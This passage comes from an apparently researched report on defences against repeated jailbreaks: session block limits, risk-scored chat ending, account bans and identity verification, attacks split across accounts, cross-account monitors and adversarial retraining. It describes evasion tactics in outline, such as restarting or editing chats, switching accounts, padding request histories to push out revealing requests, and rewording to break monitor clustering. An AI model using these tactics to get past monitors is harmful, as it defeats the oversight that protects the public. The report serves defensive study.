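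However, Pfister and colleagues applied the limit only to sessions that had already been recorded, so they tested it on a fixed set of attacks. Blocks carried no penalty for these players, who had little reason to avoid them. Someone who knew about the limit could ask milder questions first, or leave after two blocks and come back. The 75% figure is therefore probably too high for attackers who know the rule.

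A real product might also count blocks over a shorter period. Each session in the study covered all of a player's attempts at a level, which could include more than 100 prompts. Counting blocks over a session that long is closer to counting them across an entire account than to restarting the count with each new chat.

### What a limit costs ordinary users

Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so the researchers had to construct the ordinary users. They used 1,000 prompts from a public collection of general requests and 60 borderline prompts that they wrote themselves, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. They then calculated how many artificial sessions would survive, using the same session lengths as the attackers' sessions. For a session of L requests, each with an independent chance p of a false flag, the chance of staying below a limit of T flags is:

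**Σ C(L, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(L − k), for k from 0 to T − 1**

Here C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the L requests receive a flag.

With GPT-4o mini, the combined defence wrongly blocked 2.2% of the general prompts and 32.2% of the borderline ones. If sessions have ten requests but end early at the third flag, these rates imply that 99.9% of users sending general prompts would finish, but only 33% of those sending borderline prompts. The 33% is very uncertain because it is based on few prompts. The study's 95% confidence interval for the borderline false-block rate is 20.6% to 45.6%, so anywhere from 9% to 66% of these users could finish.

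The formula also assumes that one false flag doesn't make another more likely, but a person usually asks several questions about the same subject. In open-ended chat, the word filter blocked every message that contained "password" or "secret", so someone with three questions about password security could easily reach the limit.

This clustering can greatly increase the share of sessions that a limit ends. If the 2.2% average came from 4.4% of users who had half their requests flagged, and nobody else had any flagged, a limit of three flags would end about 4.2% of ten-request sessions, compared with the 0.1% that the independent model predicts. The study didn't have real users' sessions, but a developer could check for clustering by counting the flags in theirs.

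Some harm to users doesn't appear in the completion rate. The long instructions shortened GPT-4's typical reply to harmless requests by about 15%, even when the model didn't refuse.

The best limit for Gandalf may be wrong elsewhere, because the task was narrow and the models are now old. With better models, a strict limit could end fewer legitimate users' sessions. Under the long instructions, GPT-4o mini wrongly refused 11.9% of the borderline prompts, while the larger GPT-4o refused none.

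### Ending a conversation by its risk score

A simple count of blocks gives every flag the same weight, regardless of the filter's confidence. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a tutor that slows or pauses a student's session after a number of consecutive blocks. If any harmless message resets the count, an attacker can avoid the limit by asking harmless questions between attacks.

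In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) instead score the risk of each turn and end the conversation when the score first crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, they collect malicious conversations, mark where the target model first gave a harmful reply, and find the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of them in time. If new attacks come from the same source as those examples, the method guarantees that at least a chosen share of them, such as 90%, will end before the user sees a harmful reply.

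The guarantee doesn't limit false blocks, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would also satisfy it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the system to end 5% of harmless conversations, attacks still succeeded in 3.4% to 12.5% of simulated conversations. The success rate was higher in conversations built from a fixed set of attacks written by Scale AI's red-teamers, at 19.8% against a normally configured model and 47.2% against one instructed to favour compliance.

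*THRD* (2026), another system that scores risk over several turns, had an even clearer problem with false blocks. At its strictest setting, it missed fewer than 3% of attack conversations but flagged nearly every harmless query. A looser setting still flagged just under 20% of them, which is far too many for most products.

Conf-Guard's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of succeeding in each conversation, opening ten would give them a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

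### Opening a new chat or editing an old message

Anthropic's Claude models can end a conversation in some of the company's products. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation*, Claude should do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user fail, or when the user asks it to. The user then can't send new messages in that conversation, but can start a new one or edit and retry earlier messages.

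Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* reports that Anthropic introduced the feature to protect the model's possible welfare. It is therefore unsurprising that a determined searcher can get around it. Under a rule Anthropic added in October 2026, the feature remains the main response to people who are abusive towards Claude. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't explicitly mention banning them.

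A new chat gives an attacker a fresh set of attempts. In the shoe-shop example with a limit of three flags, an attacker who always starts again would need 20 attempts on average, the same as without the limit, and would restart about six times. The limit would delay the attacker by about a minute if each restart takes ten seconds, or about six hours if each takes an hour.

Restarting takes more work when an attack depends on the earlier conversation, because the attacker has to rebuild it. Editing an earlier message avoids most of that work. According to an Anthropic help page, editing creates a new branch that continues from the point of the edit. The branch keeps the useful replies before that point and leaves out the refusal after it. The volunteers who evolved images of shoes and faces wanted a similar way to keep their best image.

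For example, an attacker might need six messages to reach a promising point, where the next request has a 5% chance of working. That request would need 20 tries on average, which takes 140 messages if the attacker starts a new chat each time and 26 if they edit the last message instead. The new chats may also fail to reach the same point, since the model's replies vary.

A developer can allow branching, which is useful for ordinary work, and still limit this kind of search by counting flags across all branches. If the developer counted only flags on the current branch, the count would fall each time the attacker edited out a failure.

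### Counting across an account

To counter attackers who repeatedly open new chats, a system needs memory that carries over between them. OpenAI has developed short notes called safety summaries, which bring safety-relevant context from earlier conversations into later ones. The company says a request can look harmless unless the system also knows about a related one in a previous chat. OpenAI describes the summaries mainly as a way to recognise signs of distress or harmful intent, but they could also reduce what an attacker gains by starting a new chat.

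ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). An isolated mistake would then end only one conversation, while a user who kept opening new ones would risk losing access.

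For other violations, OpenAI can warn a user, suspend an account temporarily or close it permanently. It lists attempts to bypass safeguards as one reason for a warning, and continued violations can lead to closure. Anthropic also warns users and bans accounts for repeated violations. For customers who connect their own software to its models, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the whole account, so opening a new chat doesn't reset the count.

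Account bans are harder to escape than ended chats, but a mistaken ban also does the user more harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about one appeal in 30.

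The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals differently, or received stronger ones. The figures also don't give the overall share of false bans. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026, and some wrongly banned people presumably never appealed. The totals include bans for other reasons too, such as creating an account from an unsupported country, so they don't measure how well bans stop repeated jailbreak attempts.

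Rate limits are less drastic because they restrict how fast an account can send messages, whatever the messages contain. For example, Anthropic has measured usage on its Max subscription in five-hour periods. Anthropic's usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), also lets the company throttle access for users who break its rules.

A general limit slows scripts much more than people. If an account could send 100 messages every five hours, a script would need about three weeks to make 10,000 attempts. A person whose attempts each had a 5% chance of success would almost certainly succeed within the first five hours. To slow that person without inconveniencing everyone else, the developer would have to reduce the allowance only after suspicious requests, which would again affect users flagged by mistake. An attacker with a second account could also get around any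 limit on the first.

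## What can a defender do when attempts are spread over many accounts?

A second account gives an attacker a fresh set of attempts and lets them split a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests sent from different accounts, so that no account does anything worth a warning. A service that keeps a record of each user's requests can catch some of this splitting if the attacker uses only one account. If it can't tell which accounts belong to the same person, those records help much less, and the service needs other evidence or a way to make new accounts harder to get.

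### When each request looks innocent

Most safeguards judge one request or one conversation at a time, so they have little evidence of misuse when each answer is harmless and the harm comes from combining them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who used ChatGPT before setting off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He reportedly asked separate factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, instead of asking how to build a bomb. A filter that blocked the fireworks question would mostly stop people who had ordinary reasons to ask it.

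To measure how much splitting a task helps, the researchers wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards wrote smaller questions, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, this got the correct answer 51% of the time, compared with 1% for asking directly and at most 19% for any of four kinds of jailbreak. Against models that refused less often, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks worked as well as splitting the task, or better.

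The split-up requests were also harder to detect. A detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split-up requests. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless requests were biology questions that leading models readily answer, so the detector had to tell harmful technical questions from harmless ones.

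### Remembering what one user has asked

Brown and colleagues then tested two defences that judge a user's history across conversations. With a *rolling window*, a classifier reads the user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 because its input length is limited. An attacker can defeat it by sending harmless requests until the revealing ones drop out of the window. With a *buffer*, the service scores every request as it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. The classifier reads those together and decides whether to cut the user off.

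Suppose an attacker sends ten requests that belong to a harmful task, spread evenly among ordinary ones, and that one ordinary request in ten looks equally suspicious. If the classifier can read 30 requests, this is how many of the ten it will see on average:

| Ordinary requests mixed in | Rolling window of the last 30 | Buffer of the 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 3 | 10 |
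| 390 | Fewer than 1 | 6 |

Padding does less damage to the buffer because a harmless request can push out a revealing one only if it looks at least as suspicious. But it still does some. About 40 of an honest user's 400 requests would look suspicious, enough to fill the buffer. The classifier would then have to distinguish that user's 30 false alarms from the attacker's 24 false alarms and six real signs.

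In the experiment, users had histories of 10 to 400 requests. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller Llama Guard, even though Llama Guard had been trained on these attacks. The benefit seems to depend on how well the classifier can reason about several requests at once. Heavy padding still greatly increased false alarms for every classifier.

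Both defences also require the service to know that all the requests come from one user. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could switch between accounts, but point out that this takes effort and may look unusual.

### Linked accounts and combined answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service can do if an attacker's accounts leave no sign that they belong together. It distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example through an account or its metadata. An *access coalition* is a person or group who can combine a set of answers. One person with five accounts may form five linkable groups and still combine the answers from all of them. Five colleagues who share a login form one linkable group, though they may never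 combine their answers.

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. They could belong to one attacker or to three strangers doing ordinary work, and the service's records could be identical in both cases. Any defence that relies on those records would then treat the two cases alike, either helping the attacker or blocking the strangers. A better classifier would identify more accurately what each request provides, but not who would combine the answers.

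### A single attempt

The researchers first consider an attacker who plans every request in advance and doesn't retry. They assume the defender remembers all requests, knows exactly what each one provides, and lacks only the knowledge of who combines the answers.

This defender can stop a task by blocking just one of its necessary parts. But if 20 honest people ask for the same part, and nothing distinguishes them from the attacker, blocking the attacker half the time means blocking ten of those people on average. The lowest attack success rate the defender can achieve is then:

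**1 − B ÷ D**

B is the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In the researchers' data, D was 17.5% of the honest requests that asked for the same things as an attack. A defender willing to block only 1% of those requests would therefore let about 94% of attacks through.

The defender does much better if honest users are recognisable. If they return through familiar accounts while the attacker always uses new ones, the service can refuse newcomers who ask for a sensitive part. Under the most favourable grouping, this stopped every attack and blocked only 0.8% of the matching honest requests. Most groupings helped less. Across 800 random ones, the median attack success rate was 80% when the service refused newcomers within a 1% limit on false blocks.

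### What retries change

A defender loses most of the advantage of recognising users when attackers can retry. Under the favourable grouping and the same 1% limit, the lowest possible attack success rate is zero when attackers get one attempt at each part, 37% when they get two, and 92% when they get sixteen.

Part of this rise comes from how Sun and colleagues count false blocks. Honest users also retry, and each further block counts towards the 1% limit. If the limit applied instead to the share of honest tasks that never get through, the ideal defender's trade-off would be the same for any number of retries. Real filters have a further problem, because a new wording or a new account can change their decision. In a setting that favoured the defender, one retry raised attack success from 9% to about 99% against one filter and from zero to about 99% against another.

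The attacker can also learn from each decision. In 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker who always used the same approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. Another attacker saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request, and reached 99.4% using Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries several options and increasingly favours those that have worked. An attacker who knew every approach's true chance of success in advance reached 99.8%.

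This is the outer loop with the least possible feedback, and a person could run it with a notebook. The service can't learn from its own decisions in the same way, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

### Ten policies and 91 tasks

The main test used 91 programming tasks with a harmful purpose, which ran only on isolated computers. Two commercial models refused each task when given the whole thing, and the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone. The tasks had 365 parts in total. The researchers matched these parts with 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions and added a large set of unrelated ordinary requests. To count as usable, a policy could block no more than 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

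None of the ten policies tested was adequate, including one with no defence and one that used exact knowledge of what every request provided. The table shows some results for a single attempt on the main evaluation tasks, along with results for a hypothetical defender who knows who will combine the answers.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Matched honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
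| AI judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Clusters of similar requests, with an AI judge | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known parts, with a record of what the service has released | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact knowledge, a separate record for each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

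Of the two records based on exact knowledge, the single record for all users treats unrelated people as if they were working together, while separate records fail to link the attempts of an attacker who keeps changing accounts. When matched honest requests were most numerous, every policy within both limits let through at least 99% of attacks after one attempt and 100% after two on types of task absent from the defences' training.

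### How far the result reaches

The theoretical limit is more convincing than the scores of the practical defences. All four AI judges used the same small model (2 billion parameters) and read only the first 400 characters of the current request. The matched requests were typically over 6,000 characters long and began with a block of background text, so those 400 characters almost never included the actual question. Better judges might score considerably higher, although they still couldn't tell who combined the answers.

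The learning experiment also assumed that earlier attempts did not affect how the service responded to later ones. If the service became stricter after a burst of similar requests, what the attacker learned would be less reliable. Practice attempts also use up requests and accounts, which matters if those cost money.

Whether an all-user record is practical depends on how many honest people make requests that match part of an attack. The 22.3% false-block rate applies only to those requests. When Sun and colleagues simulated traffic in which they were very rare, the all-user record blocked about one in 6,500 honest requests and still stopped every attack. A developer might accept that rate for dangerous biology, but in cybersecurity the same policy would repeatedly block professionals, even if the overall rate were tiny.

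Public data don't show how often real attackers can keep their accounts from being linked, or how honest users' requests are grouped, so the researchers had to construct the traffic. The result therefore shows what a service can't do without further evidence, but not how often it lacks that evidence.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

Accounts used by the same person often have similarities that a defender can look for. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic, because the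 language model reviews so few requests.

The researchers hid attacks on cybersecurity exercises among harmless coding and web tasks. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% with the same rate of wrongful refusals. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so the attacker may have received useful answers before being caught.

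The improvement was larger when there were only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one. A popular service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a 1.47% error rate across 10 million conversations would mean 147,000 errors.

Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They could delay detection by changing file names and vocabulary so that related requests fell into different groups, and Brown and colleagues revised the grouping in response. The monitor also turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks. People refined their attacks by reusing variants of earlier ones, even after switching accounts, and the similarities let the monitor link their attempts.

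These results do not contradict Sun and colleagues' test, in which clustering failed. The harmless traffic in the monitor's test was mostly unrelated to the attacks, so unusual requests stood out, whereas Sun and colleagues surrounded each attack with honest requests for the same functions. Clustering can find unusual activity across accounts, but it may not separate an attacker from several professionals doing similar work.

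Delayed checks give a service more time to find links between accounts and more evidence about what users did with the answers. They can end a long campaign, as when Anthropic connected activity across sessions and banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign, but attackers keep any answers they have already received. A service could hold sensitive answers until it finishes checking, but honest users would have to wait too.

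### Making new accounts expensive

Charging for each account deters attackers only if the price is high. In Sun and colleagues' test, attackers facing defences that stayed within the false-block limits needed about 3.5 accounts per task on average. At $20 an account, each task would cost about $70, which would deter casual users more than criminals or governments.

Defenders can set stricter limits on the number of accounts per person. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that organisations need a government-issued ID to unlock some advanced models through OpenAI's API, and that each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone with a single ID would need at least 270 days to verify four organisations. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) says the rule completely prevents people from hoarding and reselling accounts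 in bulk. That probably overstates its effect, since attackers can borrow or steal IDs, or take over verified accounts.

Most chat users don't face this rule. OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks users for proof of identity and can't make exceptions. Anthropic asks for verification when people use certain capabilities or during routine checks, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A determined attacker may therefore still have unverified accounts to use, though perhaps not for the most sensitive work.

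### Approved access in 2026

Developers increasingly reserve their weakest restrictions for approved customers. OpenAI argues in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should have broad access to advanced cyber capabilities, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. Such schemes let a service recognise honest professionals, and Sun and colleagues found that a service that can do so could block attackers with few false blocks. Once those professionals are approved, the service can be stricter with everyone else without wrongly blocking as many honest users.

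How widely to grant access to powerful cyber tools is disputed. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

By the end of November, OpenAI offered two levels of approved access, Blue and Red, under the name Daybreak. Blue reduces refusals on some models for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red covers more advanced security testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Customers may not resell access or pass other people's requests through it. Either would hide many strangers behind one trusted account. Since September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys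 for trusted cyber access*, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026 and excludes people on the free plan. Applicants must give identity details, describe their security work and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Anthropic limits individual applicants to the Defense level.

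Neither company has published figures showing how much these schemes reduce misuse. An approved employee can still misuse their access, and an attacker can compromise an approved organisation, but the service would at least know whose access to withdraw.

### Privacy and access

Identity checks create records that someone could steal or demand. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer objected that users would have little recourse if a verification company went bankrupt or was hacked. TechRadar reported similar worries among Claude users. Anthropic replies that its partner Persona holds the ID images and selfies, that Anthropic doesn't copy them or use them for training, and that contracts restrict what its partners may do with them. It makes an exception for valid legal demands. These commitments protect against commercial reuse better than against a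 breach, because Persona still has the images.

Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as another option. In principle, these could let someone prove that they hold only one account without revealing their name, but the credentials would be less useful for helping a service judge whether that person has a legitimate reason for sensitive work.

Storing users' requests raises privacy problems. Some organisations pay for arrangements under which the developer doesn't keep their data, which leaves little history for a stateful defence to use. Anthropic told such organisations in its *Cyber Use Case* form that they were not currently eligible for relaxed cyber safeguards. OpenAI handles approval and data retention separately, but requires customers who use its GPT-6 Cyber model without data retention to set up Private Safety Processing. Clustering requests across accounts raises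 a greater privacy concern than storing one user's history, because it can bring a stranger's conversation into the review of someone else's.

Approval can also favour people with institutional ties. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company within three hours. It suggests that early approvals went to people with published work and ties to a known organisation. A capable newcomer may have neither. Anthropic also rejects digital and temporary paper IDs, so some honest people can't complete the check.

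An appeal process matters more as identity checks spread, because a wrongly rejected person can't just open another account. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complained in August 2025 that OpenAI had accepted their ID but still refused them access, with no explanation or second try. Anthropic now allows several attempts at verification and offers a help form and an appeal against bans.

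Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

The security expert Alex Stamos criticised the government's related action against Anthropic's Fable 5, which had led the company to withdraw the model. He said that an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, showed only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). If he is right, restricting access to one model mainly sends attackers to other models and deprives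 honest users of a tool. The case for restriction is stronger when a model can do something that freely available ones can't.

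## Does retraining on the failures people find keep up with them?

Locking out one attacker leaves the model's weaknesses in place for the next. A developer can try to remove them with *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training it to handle them correctly. This process can be repeated, with people searching each new version for failures. In the two most informative tests with human attackers, failures took roughly two to five times as much effort to find after training, but people kept finding them.

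### Early rounds with people

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) ran three such rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. The models grew more robust as the rounds went on. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran twenty rounds of about a day each, using ten short passages. One group of crowdworkers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements with no model to fool.

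For the first four rounds, the third group's ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. By the twentieth round, the model trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Workers also fooled the updated model less often over time, while they fooled the unchanged one at roughly the same rate throughout. But even with about 700 training examples per passage, the best model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. It also had no clear advantage on standard tests that used other passages.

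In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long attackers needed to get past a filter. They trained the filter to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and paid contractors to write injuries it would miss. The training data were examples contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those, and rewrites made with a tool that highlighted the words that influenced the filter and suggested replacements.

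| How contractors searched | Minutes per failure before training | Minutes per failure after training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 44 |
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |

The 44-minute figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Training on the handwritten examples and their paraphrases already made the tool-assisted search slower, so the benefit carried over to a different method of attack. The attacks that beat the final filter also worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures were old weaknesses that earlier searches had missed.

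Against the final filter, contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a death the text only implied. The researchers found more blatant ones by using other approaches with the same tool. The doubled times therefore apply to those contractors, and someone with better ideas might have needed less time.

### A test with 127 paid attackers

In March 2026, OpenAI published a larger comparison of people attacking a model before and after training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, which gives priority to the system's instructions, then the app developer's, then the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns. In a typical task, the system's instructions forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and the attacker tries to extract it. A short program checks each reply, so no one has to judge whether the attack worked.

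Another model generated the training attacks and revised them based on how the current version of GPT-5 Mini responded. The experiment therefore tested whether training on attacks found by a model would protect against attacks by people.

The researchers recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from a high school diploma to a PhD. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a task type and a system, refining their attacks as they went. There were 19 task types and three systems: the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its replies.

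The workers who broke a combination split its bounty, which was $30 for every worker assigned to it. Most combinations had 17 workers, so their bounty was $510. Successful workers earned more on hard combinations because fewer people split the bounty, and anyone who shared a working attack would have reduced their own payment.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
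|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Since there were only 19 task types, a "task" in these results must be one person's work on one combination. Training cut the share of tasks broken by two-thirds, even though people made more attempts. Guo and colleagues interpret the extra attempts as greater effort, but some of the increase may be because fewer people succeeded early and stopped.

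People made about 91 total attempts per task broken against the original model, 448 against the trained model and 607 with the monitor. Training therefore raised the number of attempts per break about fivefold. The monitor's effect is less certain, because the difference between the 31 tasks people broke without it and the 19 they broke with it could be due to chance.

If each of 17 people had an 11.7% chance of breaking the trained model and their results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them would break it. That chance would be lower if some task types were hard for everyone.

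### What a constant chance per attempt would predict

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the formula for blind repetition would predict these results:

| System | Predicted share of tasks broken | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 36.2% |
| Trained model | 19% | 11.7% |
| Trained model with monitor | 8% | 7.1% |

The trained model has the largest gap, and rounding can't explain it. Its success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 0.35% to 0.45%, which would give a prediction of 17% to 21%.

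Successes must have been concentrated in fewer tasks than the formula assumes. If the 0.4% covers all of the roughly 13,900 attempts on the trained model, there were about 56 successes, but people broke only 31 tasks, so some people must have succeeded more than once on the same task. Differences in persistence would also lower the share of tasks broken, because one person's hundredth attempt at a task is less likely to be the first to succeed than another person's first attempt at a new task.

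To illustrate how uneven the chances might have been, suppose some tasks were vulnerable to the person attacking them, with a fixed chance of success per attempt, and the rest were impossible for that person. The original model's figures would fit if 74% of tasks were vulnerable, with a 2.0% chance per attempt. The trained model's figures would fit if 16% were vulnerable, with a 2.5% chance per attempt.

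On this reading, training made attacks on most tasks fail but did little to protect the rest. Other patterns could produce the same averages, and the model assumes that everyone made the same number of attempts. Results for each person and task type would show whether the remaining successes came from a few skilled workers or from a few badly protected tasks. If they came from the tasks, the developer would know which ones to fix next.

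### Do attack and defence improve together?

Guo and colleagues also froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually. The monitor slowed the attacker's progress, but an attacker has time to learn the weaknesses of a model that no longer changes.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examined what happens when the defender keeps changing. In each of 24 iterations, an attacking model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 forbidden requests and then learned from which ones had worked. The defending model also trained on successful attacks after every second iteration in one run, but stayed frozen in another.

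Tava compared each new attack with the most similar one from the previous iteration. The new attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded than if it had failed. This resembles heritability, since some of an attack's advantage carried over to later ones like it. Retraining the defender didn't remove the advantage, which was 14.1 points just after an update and 12.7 points when the defender hadn't changed.

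Changing the defender affected how soon the attacker settled on one style. Tava measured the variety of attacks by the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request, expressed as a percentage of its starting value.

| Measure | Frozen defender | Co-trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Variety left after 12 iterations | 50% | 89% |
| Variety left after 24 iterations | 52% | 55% |
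| Success against the original defender after 12 iterations | 61% | 50% |
| Success against the original defender after 24 iterations | 67% | 84% |

Retraining the defender delayed the loss of variety by about six iterations, but by the end, at least 80% of the attacks in each run began with the same four words. A model trained on a narrow set of attacks may remain weak against others.

The co-trained defender did no better than the frozen one in the last four iterations. Between 57% and 65% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen defender. The co-trained defender had learned to favour the safe response in the examples it trained on, but new attacks still succeeded.

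This is weak evidence about retraining on a larger scale. Each update used at most 64 attacks, and there was only one run per condition. The two runs had already diverged before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical. The attackers were models rather than people, who might respond to a changing defender by trying something completely different.

In the experiment by Man and colleagues on safe explanations, the defence improved early and then levelled off. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, attacks succeeded against the first guardrail in 51.0% of scenarios. Two updates lowered this to 32.7%, but two more did not lower it further. The attacker continued to gain 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points per round against the current guardrail, or only one to three of the 65 scenarios.

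An older attacker was sometimes more dangerous than the newest one. The third update of the guardrail was weakest against the second version of the attacker, even though two later versions existed. Man and colleagues therefore kept every version as a possible training opponent, because training only against the latest could reopen weaknesses that older attacks exploited.

Continued training looks more useful in *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An attacking program expanded its library of disguises from 50 to 200 by collecting public techniques, combining them and revising those that failed. A filter trained on the resulting attacks over 20 rounds. The researchers then tested the filter on families of attack they had kept out of the training. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 54% at the 50-disguise stage to 26% at the end, compared with 49% for a filter trained against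 only the original 50 disguises.

The 26% comes from a fixed set of prompts, so an attacker who adapted to the filter would probably do better. The program also kept improving, and with 150 disguises it got past the filter from the 50-disguise stage on 84% of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also attacked four models from other projects' attack-and-defence training. They succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, with an average of 3 to 21 queries, so training against one attacker had given those models little protection from a different one.

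### Repairing a filter from thirty examples

*Rapid response* means watching for attacks that get through and updating the defence from a few observed examples. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system of this kind at the security company Sangfor. It updates a small filter that checks requests and replies for other language models:

1. Staff confirm a new threat and prepare at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours of their time.
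2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
3. Automated checks remove faulty examples and many that the filter already handles well, in about three hours.
4. The filter retrains on the new examples along with those kept from earlier rounds, in about six hours.

The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on the same work. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and the staff took over.

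Ming and colleagues score the filter from 0 to 100, deducting points for missed attacks and false blocks. One attack disguised harmful requests as classical Chinese. After an update to counter it, the score rose from 73 to 97 on Sangfor's own examples. It also rose from 75 to 94 on a separate set reproduced from a published attack of the same kind, so the update covered related attacks that the filter hadn't trained on.

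Retraining did much less against other kinds of attack. The filter first scored 58 on requests disguised with mathematical symbols, and only 69 after five updates for other threats. Its score rose to 97 when Sangfor trained it on that disguise.

These tests used recorded traffic and reproduced attacks, so they don't show how quickly someone could get around an updated filter. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, not the longer conversations in which Scale AI's testers had most of their successes.

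### What repairs cost legitimate users

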